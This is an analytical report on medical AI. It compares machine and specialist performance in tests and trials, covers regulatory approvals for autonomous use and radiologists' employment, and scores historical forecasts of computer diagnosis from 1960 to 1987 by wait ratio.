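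Surgery is the field where machines are furthest from matching specialists in clinical trials. *Supervised autonomous robotic soft tissue surgery* (Shademan, Decker and colleagues, 2016) described a robot that joined two ends of pig bowel with more even stitches than experienced surgeons. A surgeon supervised it and adjusted some stitches. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) went further with a robot that had learned from recordings of people doing the same steps. It clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight pig gallbladders, a sequence of 17 steps, without anyone taking over. It succeeded every time but was slower than a surgeon. The organs came from dead animals, so the robot didn't have to deal with bleeding or breathing, and the 17 steps are only part of a gallbladder removal.

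### Why a result in a test may not hold in a clinic

Researchers often build test sets with far more disease than a clinic sees, so a larger share of a machine's alarms are correct in the test than in the clinic. Suppose a machine has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. If half the people in a test set have cancer, nine out of ten alarms are correct. In a screening programme with six cancers per 1,000 women, the same machine finds an average of 5.4 of the six and raises about 99 false alarms, so only one alarm in 19 is correct. Sensitivity and specificity may also change, because the healthy people in a test set are often easier or harder to judge than those who attend screening.

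The difficulty of the chosen questions can favour either machines or specialists. AuntMinnie's *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day* reported that OpenAI's o1 answered 59% of 95 questions from a radiology conference correctly, which was comparable to two senior radiologists. OpenAI's later model o3 scored 23% on the first *Radiology's Last Exam*, 60 points behind the radiologists. The score was lower because Datta and colleagues had chosen images for the exam that separate experts from beginners, not because the models had become worse.

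Journal cases favour the machine instead. The gastroenterologists in *MedReaMM* (2026) diagnosed only 10.87% of difficult cases from their own field, and the models did better. Most of the cases came from leading journals and would normally go to a team of specialists, and the gastroenterologists had to interpret the images without a radiologist. Their low score somewhat weakens the TechCrunch objection to MAI-DxO, since a lone specialist might not have done much better than the generalists. A large lead on such cases is also weak evidence of how models would compare with doctors on everyday patients.

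A machine can also lose accuracy when it moves to a different hospital. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from two US hospitals. It reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals, but 0.815 on images from a third. Pneumonia was present in 34% of the X-rays from one training hospital and about 1% of those from the other, and a network could tell almost perfectly which hospital an image came from. Recognising the hospital therefore helped predict pneumonia in images from the training hospitals, but not in images from elsewhere.

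Losses of this kind are common. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) covered 86 algorithms that researchers had tested on outside data. On that data, 70 did worse, and about a quarter of the 86 lost at least 0.10 on a scale like the AUC. The problem occurs even in screening for diabetic retinopathy, the best-established success. *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study of Seven Automated Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Systems* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) tested seven systems on photographs of 23,724 US veterans, and the systems' sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) followed Google's system in Thai clinics, where it rejected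 21% of the photographs as too poor to grade, often because nurses had taken them in rooms that were too bright.

So the date when AI matched specialists on a test applies only to the best system on a particular set of cases, and other systems may be years behind it. This limit also applies to the newest imaging models. A July 2026 review described in AlphaGalileo's *Medical imaging foundation models face the clinical reality test* found that the evidence for them still comes mostly from public benchmarks, stored data and controlled settings.

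### The dates

The dates below are those of the first public report. "Not shown" means that no study described above meets the definition.

| Task | Test parity | Trial parity | Unmet or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy screening | November 2016 | 2018 against preset minimums, 2022 against specialists | Large differences between products |
| Mammography screening | 2019, against the average radiologist | 2023 for part of the reading, safety confirmed January 2026 | Screening without any radiologist |
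| Chest X-rays, single findings | 2018 for 11 of 14 findings | Not shown | The 2017 claim for pneumonia is disputed |
| Skin lesions | January 2017 | 2019 on a lenient reading | Disputed, because prospective results conflict |
| Pathology slides | December 2017, for cancer in lymph nodes | Not shown | Pathologists worked under a time limit |
| Abdominal CT, whole scan | September 2026 | Not shown | No patient history, one type of scan |
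| Difficult radiology cases of all kinds | Unmet, though accuracy was close by July 2026 | Not shown | Models are too confident when wrong |
| Diagnosis from written cases | November 2023, against generalists | Not shown | Parity with specialists or teams |
| Diagnosis by text conversation | January 2024, against primary care doctors | March 2026, provisional | One study of 100 patients |
| Empathy of written replies | April 2023 | Not shown | Raters were rarely the patients |
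| Clinical notes and summaries | September 2023 | 2025, for drafting only | More errors than doctors in one comparison |
| Surgery on soft tissue | 2016 for supervised stitching, 2025 for one stage of an operation, both in pigs | Not shown | Whole operations, living patients |

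## What happened in hospitals and to doctors' jobs

By 2023, clinical trials supported giving machines part of the work in screening for diabetic eye disease and breast cancer. Hospitals now use AI widely as an aid but rarely let it act without a doctor. The employment figures contain no clear case of software replacing medical specialists.

### Approved devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices can be sold, publishes a list of those that use AI. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) counts 1,614 entries in the update of 4 September 2026. The FDA authorised 18 of these devices in 2016, 114 in 2020 and 335 in 2025, by date of decision. MedTech Dive gives 331 for 2025 because it used an earlier version of the list, and the FDA adds some devices late. About three-quarters of the devices are for radiology. Only nine of the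 1,430 devices authorised by December 2025 were for pathology, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

The total is a poor measure of automation, because most of these products mark, measure or prioritise images that a doctor still reads. About 97% reached the market because their makers showed they were equivalent to a product already on sale, which doesn't require proof that patients benefit. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 devices to registered prospective trials. Three devices had studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

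Approval doesn't guarantee use either. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used any AI in their practice. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents who had begun testing or using AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

### Where software may act without a doctor

Health authorities have allowed or recommended autonomous use for a few narrow tasks.

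| Task | Where | Date | What the software may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy screening | United States | April 2018 | Who needs to see an eye specialist |
| Tuberculosis screening on chest X-rays | Countries that follow World Health Organization guidance | March 2021 | Who needs further tests |
| Normal chest X-rays | European Union | 2022 | Which X-rays show nothing abnormal |
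| Suspicious skin lesions | England | May 2025, conditionally | Who doesn't need an urgent appointment with a dermatologist |
| Normal screening mammograms | European Union | September 2026 | Which mammograms are clearly normal |

The American eye-screening products have had the most time to spread. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, went on sale after its 2018 approval, and a competitor, EyeArt, followed in 2020. Since January 2021, clinics have been able to bill for the AI examination under a dedicated code. Shah, Sokol and colleagues searched for that code in the records of almost 5 million patients with diabetes at 62 healthcare organisations. *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024) reports that fewer than one patient in 1,000 had received the examination by the end of 2023. The rate barely changed, from 58 per 100,000 patients in 2021 to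 58.6 in 2023. Over the same period, the use of older remote eye imaging, in which a person reads the photographs, nearly tripled.

Those organisations aren't a representative sample of the country, and the code misses any examination that a clinic didn't bill. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with CRSToday's *AI Beyond the Clinic*, which says that payment helped move the technology to "broad deployment". *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* repeats the manufacturer's claim that more than 1,000 clinics have IDx-DR. That could be true if most of them use it on few patients. Use may also have grown since 2023. According to Retinal Physician's *DR Screening Integrated Into Epic EMR*, a third company, AEYE Health, has expanded its connection to a major hospital records system, so clinics can order the test and receive a result in under a minute. The company's announcement shows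 that access has become easier, but it doesn't show how many patients have had the test.

In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European approval for ChestLink, which reports a chest X-ray on its own if it finds nothing abnormal and leaves the rest to radiologists. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested it on stored X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. ChestLink correctly cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays and wrongly cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones. Even if these hospitals had adopted it fully, it would have removed only about one X-ray in twelve from the radiologists' workload.

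The World Health Organization's 2021 guidelines on tuberculosis allow software to replace human readers of chest X-rays when health workers screen people aged 15 or over. Many of the countries with the most tuberculosis have few radiologists, so the software there often does work that no specialist was available to do.

In May 2025, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on treatments and devices, conditionally recommended a product called DERM. Hospitals may use it for three years to sort patients whose family doctors suspect skin cancer, collecting more evidence as they do. The US has been more cautious. In January 2024, the FDA approved DermaSensor, a handheld device that helps primary care doctors assess patients but leaves the decision to refer them to the doctor.

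The newest approval is in breast screening, the field with the best trials. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced European certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). At least one radiologist must still read every other mammogram, and the certificate covers only organised screening, not women with symptoms. Vara says that about 97% of screening images turn out to be normal, but the software will clear fewer than that because it passes uncertain cases to a radiologist. Constantin also notes that the company's main study, PRAIM, tested a different way of using the software. In that large German study, radiologists still read the mammograms that the software classified as normal.

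So far, hospitals have saved more specialist work by using AI alongside radiologists than by using it in place of them. In 2021, screening clinics in the Copenhagen region began having one radiologist instead of two read the mammograms that software rated as low risk. *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, 2024) compared about 60,000 women screened before the change with about 58,000 screened after it. The number of readings fell by a third, while radiologists found more cancers and recalled fewer women. Other changes between the two periods may have contributed to the better detection, but the saving in readings follows directly from the new procedure.

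### Radiologists' jobs and pay

There is no sign in the national figures of a fall in the number of radiologists, although a third fewer readings could lead to one. In 2025, US training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 posts, 4% more than in 2024, and Mousa reports that vacancy rates were also at a record high. Lohr (2025) reported in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Mayo was using more than 250 AI models at the time. Mayo is unusually prosperous, so its growth can't be taken as typical of the whole profession.

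National headcounts are harder to compare. The Association of American Medical Colleges counted about 28,000 active radiologists in 2019, while about 37,500 radiologists were enrolled with Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, in 2023. The Association lists some subspecialists separately, so most of the gap probably comes from different definitions rather than growth.

Mousa puts radiologists' average pay in 2025 at $520,000, over 48% more than in 2015. US consumer prices rose by about 36% over that decade, so the increase after inflation was about 9%. Doximity, an online network for doctors, reported a higher average for 2025, about $571,000. The two surveys cover different doctors, so taking the starting figure from one and the final figure from the other would give the wrong trend. At either level of pay, employers aren't acting as if they expect to need fewer radiologists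 soon.

Some places have a severe shortage of radiologists. Nevada has nine per 100,000 people, and clinics there are using AI for administrative work while doctors make the final decisions on diagnoses, according to FOX News Radio's *AI Eases Nevada's Severe Radiologist Shortage* (2026). Other reported shortages are of technologists, who operate the scanners. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) describes a shortfall of about 600 technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. Software that interprets images wouldn't do their work.

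Britain has a similar shortage under a very different payment system. The Royal College of Radiologists' workforce census for 2024 estimated that the country had 29% fewer radiologists than it needed. The workforce grew by about 5% that year, while demand for CT and MRI scans grew by about 8%. The National Health Service spent £325 million on outside companies and extra shifts to get scans read. The College represents radiologists, so it has a reason to stress the shortage, but this spending is evidence that hospitals could not manage with the staff and software they had.

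### Pathology, dermatology and medical transcription

The fall in the number of US pathologists could easily be mistaken for an effect of automation. Metter, Colgan and colleagues (2019), in *Trends in the US and Canadian Pathologist Workforces From 2007 to 2017*, found that the number of active pathologists fell from 15,568 to 12,839 in the US, about 18%, but rose by about 20% in Canada. The FDA did not authorise the first AI software for reading prostate biopsies until 2021, so such software can't explain the US fall. Part of the fall may not be real, because a 2020 reanalysis found that the source of the US figures had left out many pathologists by listing them under subspecialties.

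In dermatology, the approvals are too recent for a fair test of whether AI replaces jobs. DermaSensor and DERM are used before the patient reaches a dermatologist, so if they reduce demand for dermatologists, referrals will fall or waiting lists will shorten before any change in the number of posts.

The clearest job losses in medicine have been among transcriptionists, who type up doctors' recorded dictation. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 95,000 of them in 2010 and 57,000 in 2016, a fall of 40%. The Bureau attributed the decline to speech recognition, electronic records that doctors fill in themselves, and companies sending the work abroad. Speech recognition displaced typists before it was as accurate as they were, because an editor could correct a machine's draft faster than a typist could produce a new one. These losses show that technology can reduce employment in health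 care, but they don't fulfil forecasts about replacing doctors.

Headcounts don't show what machines can do. Autonomous eye screening was hardly used in the US for years after a trial supported it, and transcription jobs disappeared while people still had to correct the software. The number of radiologists also depends on how many doctors choose the specialty, how many retire and how many training posts hospitals can pay for. Someone who started training in 2025 will not qualify until about 2030. The forecasts themselves could even cause a shortage if they discouraged medical students from choosing radiology. Headcounts also don't show how many radiologists hospitals would have hired without AI.

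### Why hospitals still need radiologists

Writers give several reasons for the continued demand. The evidence is strongest for the limits of the tools and for payment rules, and weakest for the idea that AI itself has increased demand.

Most radiology products look for one finding on one type of image. Mousa reports that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of the imaging that American radiologists do. A radiologist who wanted help with a whole day's work would need dozens of products and would have to combine their answers. Accuracy often falls when a product is used at a new hospital, and checking the output takes time. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says that detection and triage programs can slow radiologists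 down by making them work out which alerts are false. This explanation fits the decade after 2016 well, but it may become weaker now that a model has matched radiologists on whole abdominal scans, which first happened in September 2026.

The best evidence on how payment affects adoption comes from computer-aided detection for mammograms, an older technology that marks suspicious areas for the radiologist to look at again. The FDA approved it in 1998, and Medicare began paying about $7 extra per mammogram for it in 2001. By 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74% of American mammograms. But a study of about 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that the seven clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancers. Medicare stopped paying extra in 2018. Payment had therefore spread a tool of little value across most of the country, which makes it plausible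 that a lack of payment holds back better tools. As of mid-2024, Medicare's administrators had assigned payment for only about ten AI devices, according to trade reporting cited by IntuitionLabs.

Autonomous eye screening shows that payment alone doesn't guarantee adoption. Its use did not grow between 2021 and 2023, even though it had approval, a billing code and, for IDx-DR, a manufacturer that accepted legal liability. Shah and colleagues suggest that the obstacles include cost, lack of awareness and difficulty fitting the test into a clinic's routine. A primary care clinic has to buy a camera, train someone to use it and find time to take the photographs during a visit about something else.

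Liability is an obstacle to using software without a doctor, but nobody has measured how much difference it makes. Mousa quotes malpractice insurance contracts that cover only readings reviewed by a licensed doctor, and one insurer sells an "Absolute AI Exclusion". Insurers fear that a single software fault could harm many patients at once. A hospital that let software sign reports without cover would take a large risk. These contracts explain why hospitals don't use software without a doctor, but not why radiologists who use it haven't become productive enough for hospitals to need fewer of them.

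The rules on approval have a similar effect. The FDA demands more evidence for autonomous products, which must also reject images that they can't read reliably. IDx-DR, for example, can be used only for adults with no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and the photographs must meet a set quality. Mousa adds that a maker needs new approval after retraining a model, but under guidance that the FDA completed in December 2024, makers can get a plan for future updates approved in advance. About 10% of the AI devices cleared in 2025 had such a plan. The FDA has been less willing to drop the initial review. In September 2026 it rejected a request by the Australian company Harrison.ai to exempt some radiology software from review if the maker already had an approved product of the same kind. *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批* (康, 2026) reports that four kinds of radiology software still need clearance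 before sale.

Another explanation is that radiologists do much more than read images. Radiologists observed at three hospitals in 2012 spent 36% of their time on interpretation. This figure is old and covers only hospital staff, and radiologists who work remotely may read images for most of the day. If software took over all the reading and nothing else changed, the same work would need 36% fewer radiologists. The other tasks therefore limit how many jobs AI could remove, but they don't explain why the number of posts has grown.

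The last explanation is that cheaper reading leads doctors to order more scans. Something like this happened when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. Between 2000 and 2008, imaging per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60%, and Mousa says that no radiologists lost their jobs. Scanners also became faster in those years, and American doctors earned more when they ordered more tests, so the switch to digital images was only one possible cause of the increase. AI can increase demand in this way only if it makes reading much faster or cheaper, and there is little evidence that it has done so outside a few programmes such as Copenhagen's. Demand for scans was already rising for other reasons, including an ageing population.

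### The New York dispute

Mitchell Katz runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the US. At a panel discussion on 25 March 2026, he argued that regulation was now the main obstacle. "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," he said, if hospitals were ready to take on the rules. He proposed that AI read mammograms first and radiologists check only the abnormal ones, to save money and screen more women. Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace* reports that two other hospital heads supported him. Sandra Scott runs a small Brooklyn hospital with little money to spare. David Lubarsky, of the Westchester Medical Center network, said that for women not at high risk, his network's AI was wrong in about three of every 10,000 negative results.

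Lubarsky's figure of three errors in 10,000 is hard to interpret. If six women in 1,000 have a cancer that screening could find, a program that called every mammogram normal would be wrong 60 times in 10,000, so three would be a large improvement. But in the Swedish MASAI trial, about 15 cancers per 10,000 women came to light between screening rounds, even though the screening used both software and radiologists. A rate of three may mean that nobody had followed the women long enough to find the cancers the AI had missed.

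Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replied that any attempt to use AI alone would immediately harm and kill patients. The Doctors Council (2026), the union for doctors in Katz's hospitals, said that technology should strengthen doctors' judgement, not replace it, and asked Katz to clarify the remarks. Seth argued in *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk -- it moves it to patients* that current AI can't weigh a finding against a patient's history and that nobody would clearly be responsible for its mistakes. Seth is a radiologist who works for Rad AI, which sells AI tools to radiologists.

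Jack Brunner, the director of radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, questioned how much replacing radiologists with AI would save. According to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, Brunner said that radiologists' labour costs less than 1% of the system's $9.2 billion budget. Replacing all of them would therefore save less than $92 million a year, while the system expects a deficit of $1.2 billion within four years. This is a good argument against the claim of major savings, but it isn't evidence about whether AI can do the work. Brunner also said that the technology wasn't ready, because it produces invented findings and the infrastructure for it is missing.

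Katz had a stronger case on mammography than the replies suggested. The Stockholm trial of 2023 had already found software alone non-inferior to two radiologists at finding cancers. Five months after the panel, Vara received European permission for much the same arrangement as Katz had described. Suhail's prediction of immediate deaths goes well beyond the available evidence. But Katz spoke of replacing a great deal of radiologists, and screening mammograms are only part of what they read. Katz also mentioned X-rays, but the Danish test of ChestLink suggests that software could safely clear only a small share of them. For most other scans, no trial had tested software without a radiologist when Katz spoke.

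## Forecasts from the first computer era, 1960 to 1987

The forecasts of the 1960s and 1970s are the easiest to score, because almost every date in them has passed. Whether they were too early or too late depends on how much of a doctor's diagnostic work the machine had to match. In 1972 a program did better than senior doctors at one narrow task, well before any of the forecast dates, but machines didn't match doctors at general diagnosis until 2023, after every one of those dates.

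### RAND's panel on automation

The best-documented forecast of the period came from RAND, a research organisation in California that worked mainly for the US military. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) asked six panels about the next fifty years, one of them on automation. They invited about 150 people, and 82 replied, including 42 RAND staff or consultants. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see a summary of the answers between rounds. The experts don't meet, so nobody defers to a forceful speaker or an eminent colleague.

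Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart. In the first, the automation panel named the major developments it expected. The second listed these developments, and for each one, members divided 100 percentage points among future periods according to how likely it was to arrive in each period. Gordon and Helmer used the answers to work out the year by which each member gave the development an even chance of arriving. In the last two rounds, members saw the majority view, and those who disagreed could give reasons for the others to consider.

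Gordon and Helmer published the panel's median year for each development, which they called the "break-even date" because the development was as likely to come before it as after it. Each break-even date is a 50% forecast, so the wait ratio can separate good forecasts from bad ones but the Brier score can't.

By the last round, the majority of the automation panel expected "automated interpretation of medical symptoms" within 20 years. A minority disagreed, arguing that some symptoms can't be expressed as numbers, and that bacteria and viruses adapt, so someone would have to keep revising the program's method. The final chart lists the developments in order of their median forecast dates. This one falls between the widespread use of computers for management decisions (1979) and a machine that scores above 150 on an IQ test (1990). A median of 1985 fits both the chart and the majority view,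 so the calculations below use that year.

Gordon and Helmer also reported that the middle half of the panels' answers ran, on average, from two-thirds to five-thirds of the median wait, which for a median of 1985 means from 1978 to 1999. Panel members were typically 90% confident that an event would happen within about 1.8 times the median wait, which here means by 2002. These are averages over many items, and the answers on medical symptoms may have been more or less spread out. Still, they suggest that a typical member would have been surprised to find the problem unsolved in 2002.

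The panel was small, with 19 questionnaires returned in the final round, and only 15% of its members took part in all four rounds. The breakdown of respondents by profession lists engineers, physical scientists, mathematicians, economists and writers, but has no category for doctors. The medical forecast therefore came mostly from people who knew about computers or forecasting rather than diagnosis.

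The forecast is also unclear about what the machine had to do. Brodman, van Woerkom and colleagues (1959), in *Interpretation of Symptoms with a Data-Processing Machine*, had already set out to show that an ordinary computer could draw correct diagnoses from symptoms. If a demonstration was enough, the event had happened five years before the panel made its forecast. But the questionnaire counted gradual developments as implemented only once their effect on society was no longer negligible. By that definition, the panel was forecasting when the machine would be in use, and its forecast had not come true by 1985.

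The panel also expected automatic translation with correct grammar between 1974 and 1979. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), RAND's retrospective on the study, counts translation among the successes but gives no date for it. If the standard is the fluent translation that neural networks brought to the main online services in 2016, the wait ratio is between 3.5 and 5.2. The panel was much better at forecasting record retrieval. It expected automated searches of legal information in the same years as translation, and LEXIS was selling them by 1973. The panel expected office automation to displace a quarter of the workforce by 1979 at the latest, but US clerical employment was still growing that year.

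Small changes in wording could move the panel's dates by years. The IQ-test item began as a question about when computers would become the most significant intelligence on Earth, and the upper quartile of the answers was "never". Gordon and Helmer then asked about a machine that "comprehends" IQ tests, and the median was 1995. When they explained that the machine only had to answer the printed questions, the median moved to 1990 and the upper quartile moved from 2025 to 2000. The medical item had no such explanation, so its median may combine answers about quite different machines.

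### Zworykin, Schwartz and Maxmen

In 1962 Vladimir Zworykin, a pioneer of television, described an imagined visit to a family doctor in 2012. *Electronics and Health Care Revisited* (Ackerman, 2000) reports that his vision centred on a diagnostic computer and an electronic record of the patient's whole life. Zworykin expected the computer to help doctors with diagnosis, not replace them, which would give them time to look after the whole patient as family doctors once had.

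Ackerman, who worked at the US National Library of Medicine, reviewed Zworykin's forecast 12 years before its target date. Diagnostic programs such as DXplain, Iliad and QMR existed by then, but the medical profession treated them as assistants, on the principle that only a doctor can make a diagnosis. Doctors had not gained any time either, and most barely had enough to make a considered diagnosis. Ackerman thought that Zworykin had foreseen the electronics well but missed the politics of the health industry. This explanation understates the programs' serious technical weaknesses.

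In *Medicine and the Computer*, the doctor William Schwartz (1970) made a stronger claim, that computers would have their main effect by "augmenting and, in some cases, largely replacing the intellectual functions of the physician". In 1987, Schwartz and two computer scientists described the article as predicting that computers would act as a powerful extension of the doctor's intellect by 2000. That date is usually attached to the stronger claim as well, but a scorer should use it only for help with diagnosis and treat the replacement of doctors' thinking as undated. Schwartz also warned that the change would bring psychological, organisational, legal, economic and technical problems, several of which later slowed the spread of autonomous eye screening.

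Jerrold Maxmen's book *The Post-Physician Era* (1976) went furthest, arguing that computers and a new kind of health worker would take over from doctors. The subtitle places this in the twenty-first century, which is too vague to give a wait ratio. Maxmen gave dates for many other forecasts, and Gordon, Mason and Truitt's *Study to Determine the Evolution of Advances in Medical Technology* (1980) lists a dozen of them. He expected an effective vaccine against colds and reliable chemical tests for psychotic disorders by 1985, and neither exists yet. He expected US life expectancy to reach 95 by 2015, but it was about 79 that year. He correctly expected a chemical treatment for gallstones by 1985, and the FDA approved one in 1983. These results suggest that Maxmen tended to expect medical advances too early, though they don't settle whether machines will replace doctors.

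### Less famous forecasts

People remember the boldest forecasts, so a sample of famous ones can make a period look more confident than it was. The 1980 study is a useful check on this bias. Theodore Gordon, who had co-written the RAND report, helped compile the study for the US Coast Guard, which wanted to know what medical technology to expect over the next 25 years.

Only one of the 33 forecasts in its chapter on diagnosis clearly describes a computer acting as a consultant. In 1977 Robert Rakel, a doctor, predicted in the magazine *Medical World News* that by 1995 computers would make consultation available to primary care doctors. Most of the others concern blood tests, scanners, probes and monitoring equipment. In several, computers or electronics play a large role in collecting data. In one of these, patients would use instruments at home by 1990 and send the readings by telephone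 to a doctor, who would still prescribe the treatment.

The collection isn't a random sample, because Gordon and colleagues chose the entries and themselves derived some of them from news items. Even so, it suggests that only a minority of medical forecasters in the 1970s were interested in computer diagnosis, and that Zworykin, Schwartz and Maxmen weren't typical of their time.

Rakel's forecast is also ambiguous, since a computer could provide consultation by giving advice or by putting the doctor in touch with a specialist. If a program that suggests diagnoses counts as consultation, the forecast came true early, because QMR and DXplain both existed by 1987. If the program has to be as reliable as a human consultant, the forecast came true decades late or not at all.

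### What the early programs could do

The strongest early result came from the University of Leeds. In 1972 Tim de Dombal and colleagues reported a trial of a program for patients who came to hospital with sudden abdominal pain. The program chose among seven possible causes by Bayes' theorem, which combines how common each disease is with how often it produces each symptom:

P(disease | symptoms) ∝ P(disease) × P(symptom 1 | disease) × P(symptom 2 | disease) × …

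Suppose appendicitis and harmless pain are equally common. One sign occurs in 80% of patients with appendicitis and 20% of those with harmless pain, and another occurs in 60% and 30%. For a patient with both signs, the odds are 0.8 × 0.6 to 0.2 × 0.3, or eight to one in favour of appendicitis. This calculation assumes that, among patients with the same condition, having one sign doesn't make the other more likely. That is often untrue, but the method can still give the right diagnosis.

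Among 304 patients, the program's diagnosis was right in 91.8% of cases and the most senior doctor's in 79.6%. The researchers followed real patients as they arrived, so on a lenient reading, a program first matched doctors in a trial for this one complaint in 1972. The program still depended on doctors to take the history, examine the patient and supply the findings.

MYCIN, developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. Its programmers wrote medical knowledge as if-then rules that linked a situation to a conclusion or action. The program chained these rules, so a rule about treatment led it to look for others that could establish whether a harmful organism was present. It accepted a conclusion once a numerical score passed a threshold. In an evaluation published in 1979, MYCIN matched doctors at recommending treatment for one disease, meningitis.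 Eight specialists judged recommendations for ten patients without knowing who had made them. They rated 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty.

INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, was meant to cover all of internal medicine. It compared a patient's findings with stored disease profiles, using three numbers for each finding: how often it occurs in the disease, how strongly it suggests the disease, and how important it is in general. A high fever, for instance, was rated more important than low back pain. The program could also set some findings aside while it compared explanations for the rest, which helped when a patient had several diseases at once.

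INTERNIST-1's developers tested it in 1982 on 19 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which contained 43 confirmed diagnoses. The program found 25 of them, the doctors who had treated the patients found 28, and the experts who discussed the cases in the journal found 35. A Google model later beat unaided doctors on cases from the same series, in the 2023 study that gives the date of test parity for written cases. INTERNIST-1 had come close to hospital doctors on this kind of test more than forty years earlier, though the sample was small and the program was well behind the experts.

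### Why doctors did not use them

In 1987, Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits tried to explain in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* why the revolution had not occurred. They wrote that few if any programs actively served as consultants to doctors, and that the main reason was that the programs were not reliable enough outside narrow fields.

Rule-based systems such as MYCIN became harder to manage as they grew. A programmer who added a rule had to anticipate how it would interact with every other rule, and new rules often interfered with old ones unexpectedly. The rules recorded what experts did but not why they did it, and the program had no overall strategy for reaching a diagnosis. Rule-based systems succeeded mainly outside medicine, in jobs such as finding faults in telephone lines, where the range of problems was limited and an occasional missed fault did less harm than a wrong diagnosis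 in a seriously ill patient. Within medicine, they worked for a few small tasks, including interpreting lung-function tests.

Programs that matched patients to disease profiles had different problems. They handled the many ways one disease can appear badly, and they couldn't track an illness as it developed. They also couldn't account for the effects of earlier treatment or of one disease on another, or explain to a doctor how they had reached a conclusion. These weaknesses may not show up in the average score on a set of cases, because a program can score well overall and still fail badly on a particular patient.

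Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits put their hopes in programs that would reason about causes. These programs linked diseases to their effects in the body, so they could work forwards from a suspected disease or backwards from a finding. If a patient had lost too little blood to explain a severe anaemia, for instance, the program would look for another cause or treat the laboratory result as a possible error. But this reasoning was too slow to be practical on the computers of the time, unless the program used it only for the difficult parts of a case.

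Medical AI researchers of this era reportedly came to believe that only programs with knowledge of causes and effects could handle the variety of real illness. They were right about the weaknesses of existing programs but seem to have been wrong about the solution. The system that outperformed doctors in 2023 was a language model trained on large amounts of text, without a hand-written network of causes and effects. Experts can therefore understand why current methods fail without knowing which method will replace them.

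The Leeds program was accurate in a narrow field but still did not become routine in most hospitals, so reliability wasn't the only obstacle. Doctors had to record each patient's findings in a standard form, and the program's figures on how often each symptom occurred came from patients in Leeds. In a later trial of more than 16,000 patients at eight British hospitals, published in 1986, the share of correct first diagnoses rose from about 46% to 65% after the program was introduced. That was a large improvement, but 65% was still well below the 91.8% in Leeds. The hospitals had also introduced standard forms and given doctors feedback on their results, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the program.

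The 1987 article also assessed Schwartz's forecast for 2000, when a little over half the time had passed. It said it was still possible that a range of programs would be able to "greatly assist the physician" by then, but highly unlikely that this would happen much sooner. The article was right that it would not happen much sooner. For 2000 itself, the article claimed only that such help was possible. This was weaker than Schwartz's forecast in 1970, when he had written of computers replacing some of doctors' intellectual work.

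### The wait ratios

Under the narrow reading below, a forecast is fulfilled when a program matches doctors at diagnosing one kind of complaint, which happened in Leeds in 1972. The broad reading requires a machine to match general doctors on difficult cases from many fields, which happened with written cases in November 2023.

| Forecast | Made | Year named | Wait ratio, narrow | Wait ratio, broad |
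|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zworykin, a diagnostic computer for the family doctor | 1962 | 2012 | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| RAND panel, automated interpretation of symptoms | 1964 | 1985 | 0.38 | 2.8 |
| Schwartz, an extension of the doctor's intellect | 1970 | 2000 | 0.07 | 1.8 |
| Maxmen, a post-physician era | 1976 | None | None | None |
| Rakel, computer consultation for primary care | 1977 | 1995 | Already achieved | 2.6 |
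| Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits, programs that greatly assist doctors | 1987 | 2000, as a possibility | Already achieved | 2.8 |

All three forecasts that can be scored on the narrow reading were much too late, while all five were too early on the broad reading, with a median ratio of about 2.6. The result for RAND doesn't depend on choosing 1985 as the median. Its narrow and broad ratios are 0.53 and 3.9 if the true median was 1979, and 0.31 and 2.3 if it was 1990.

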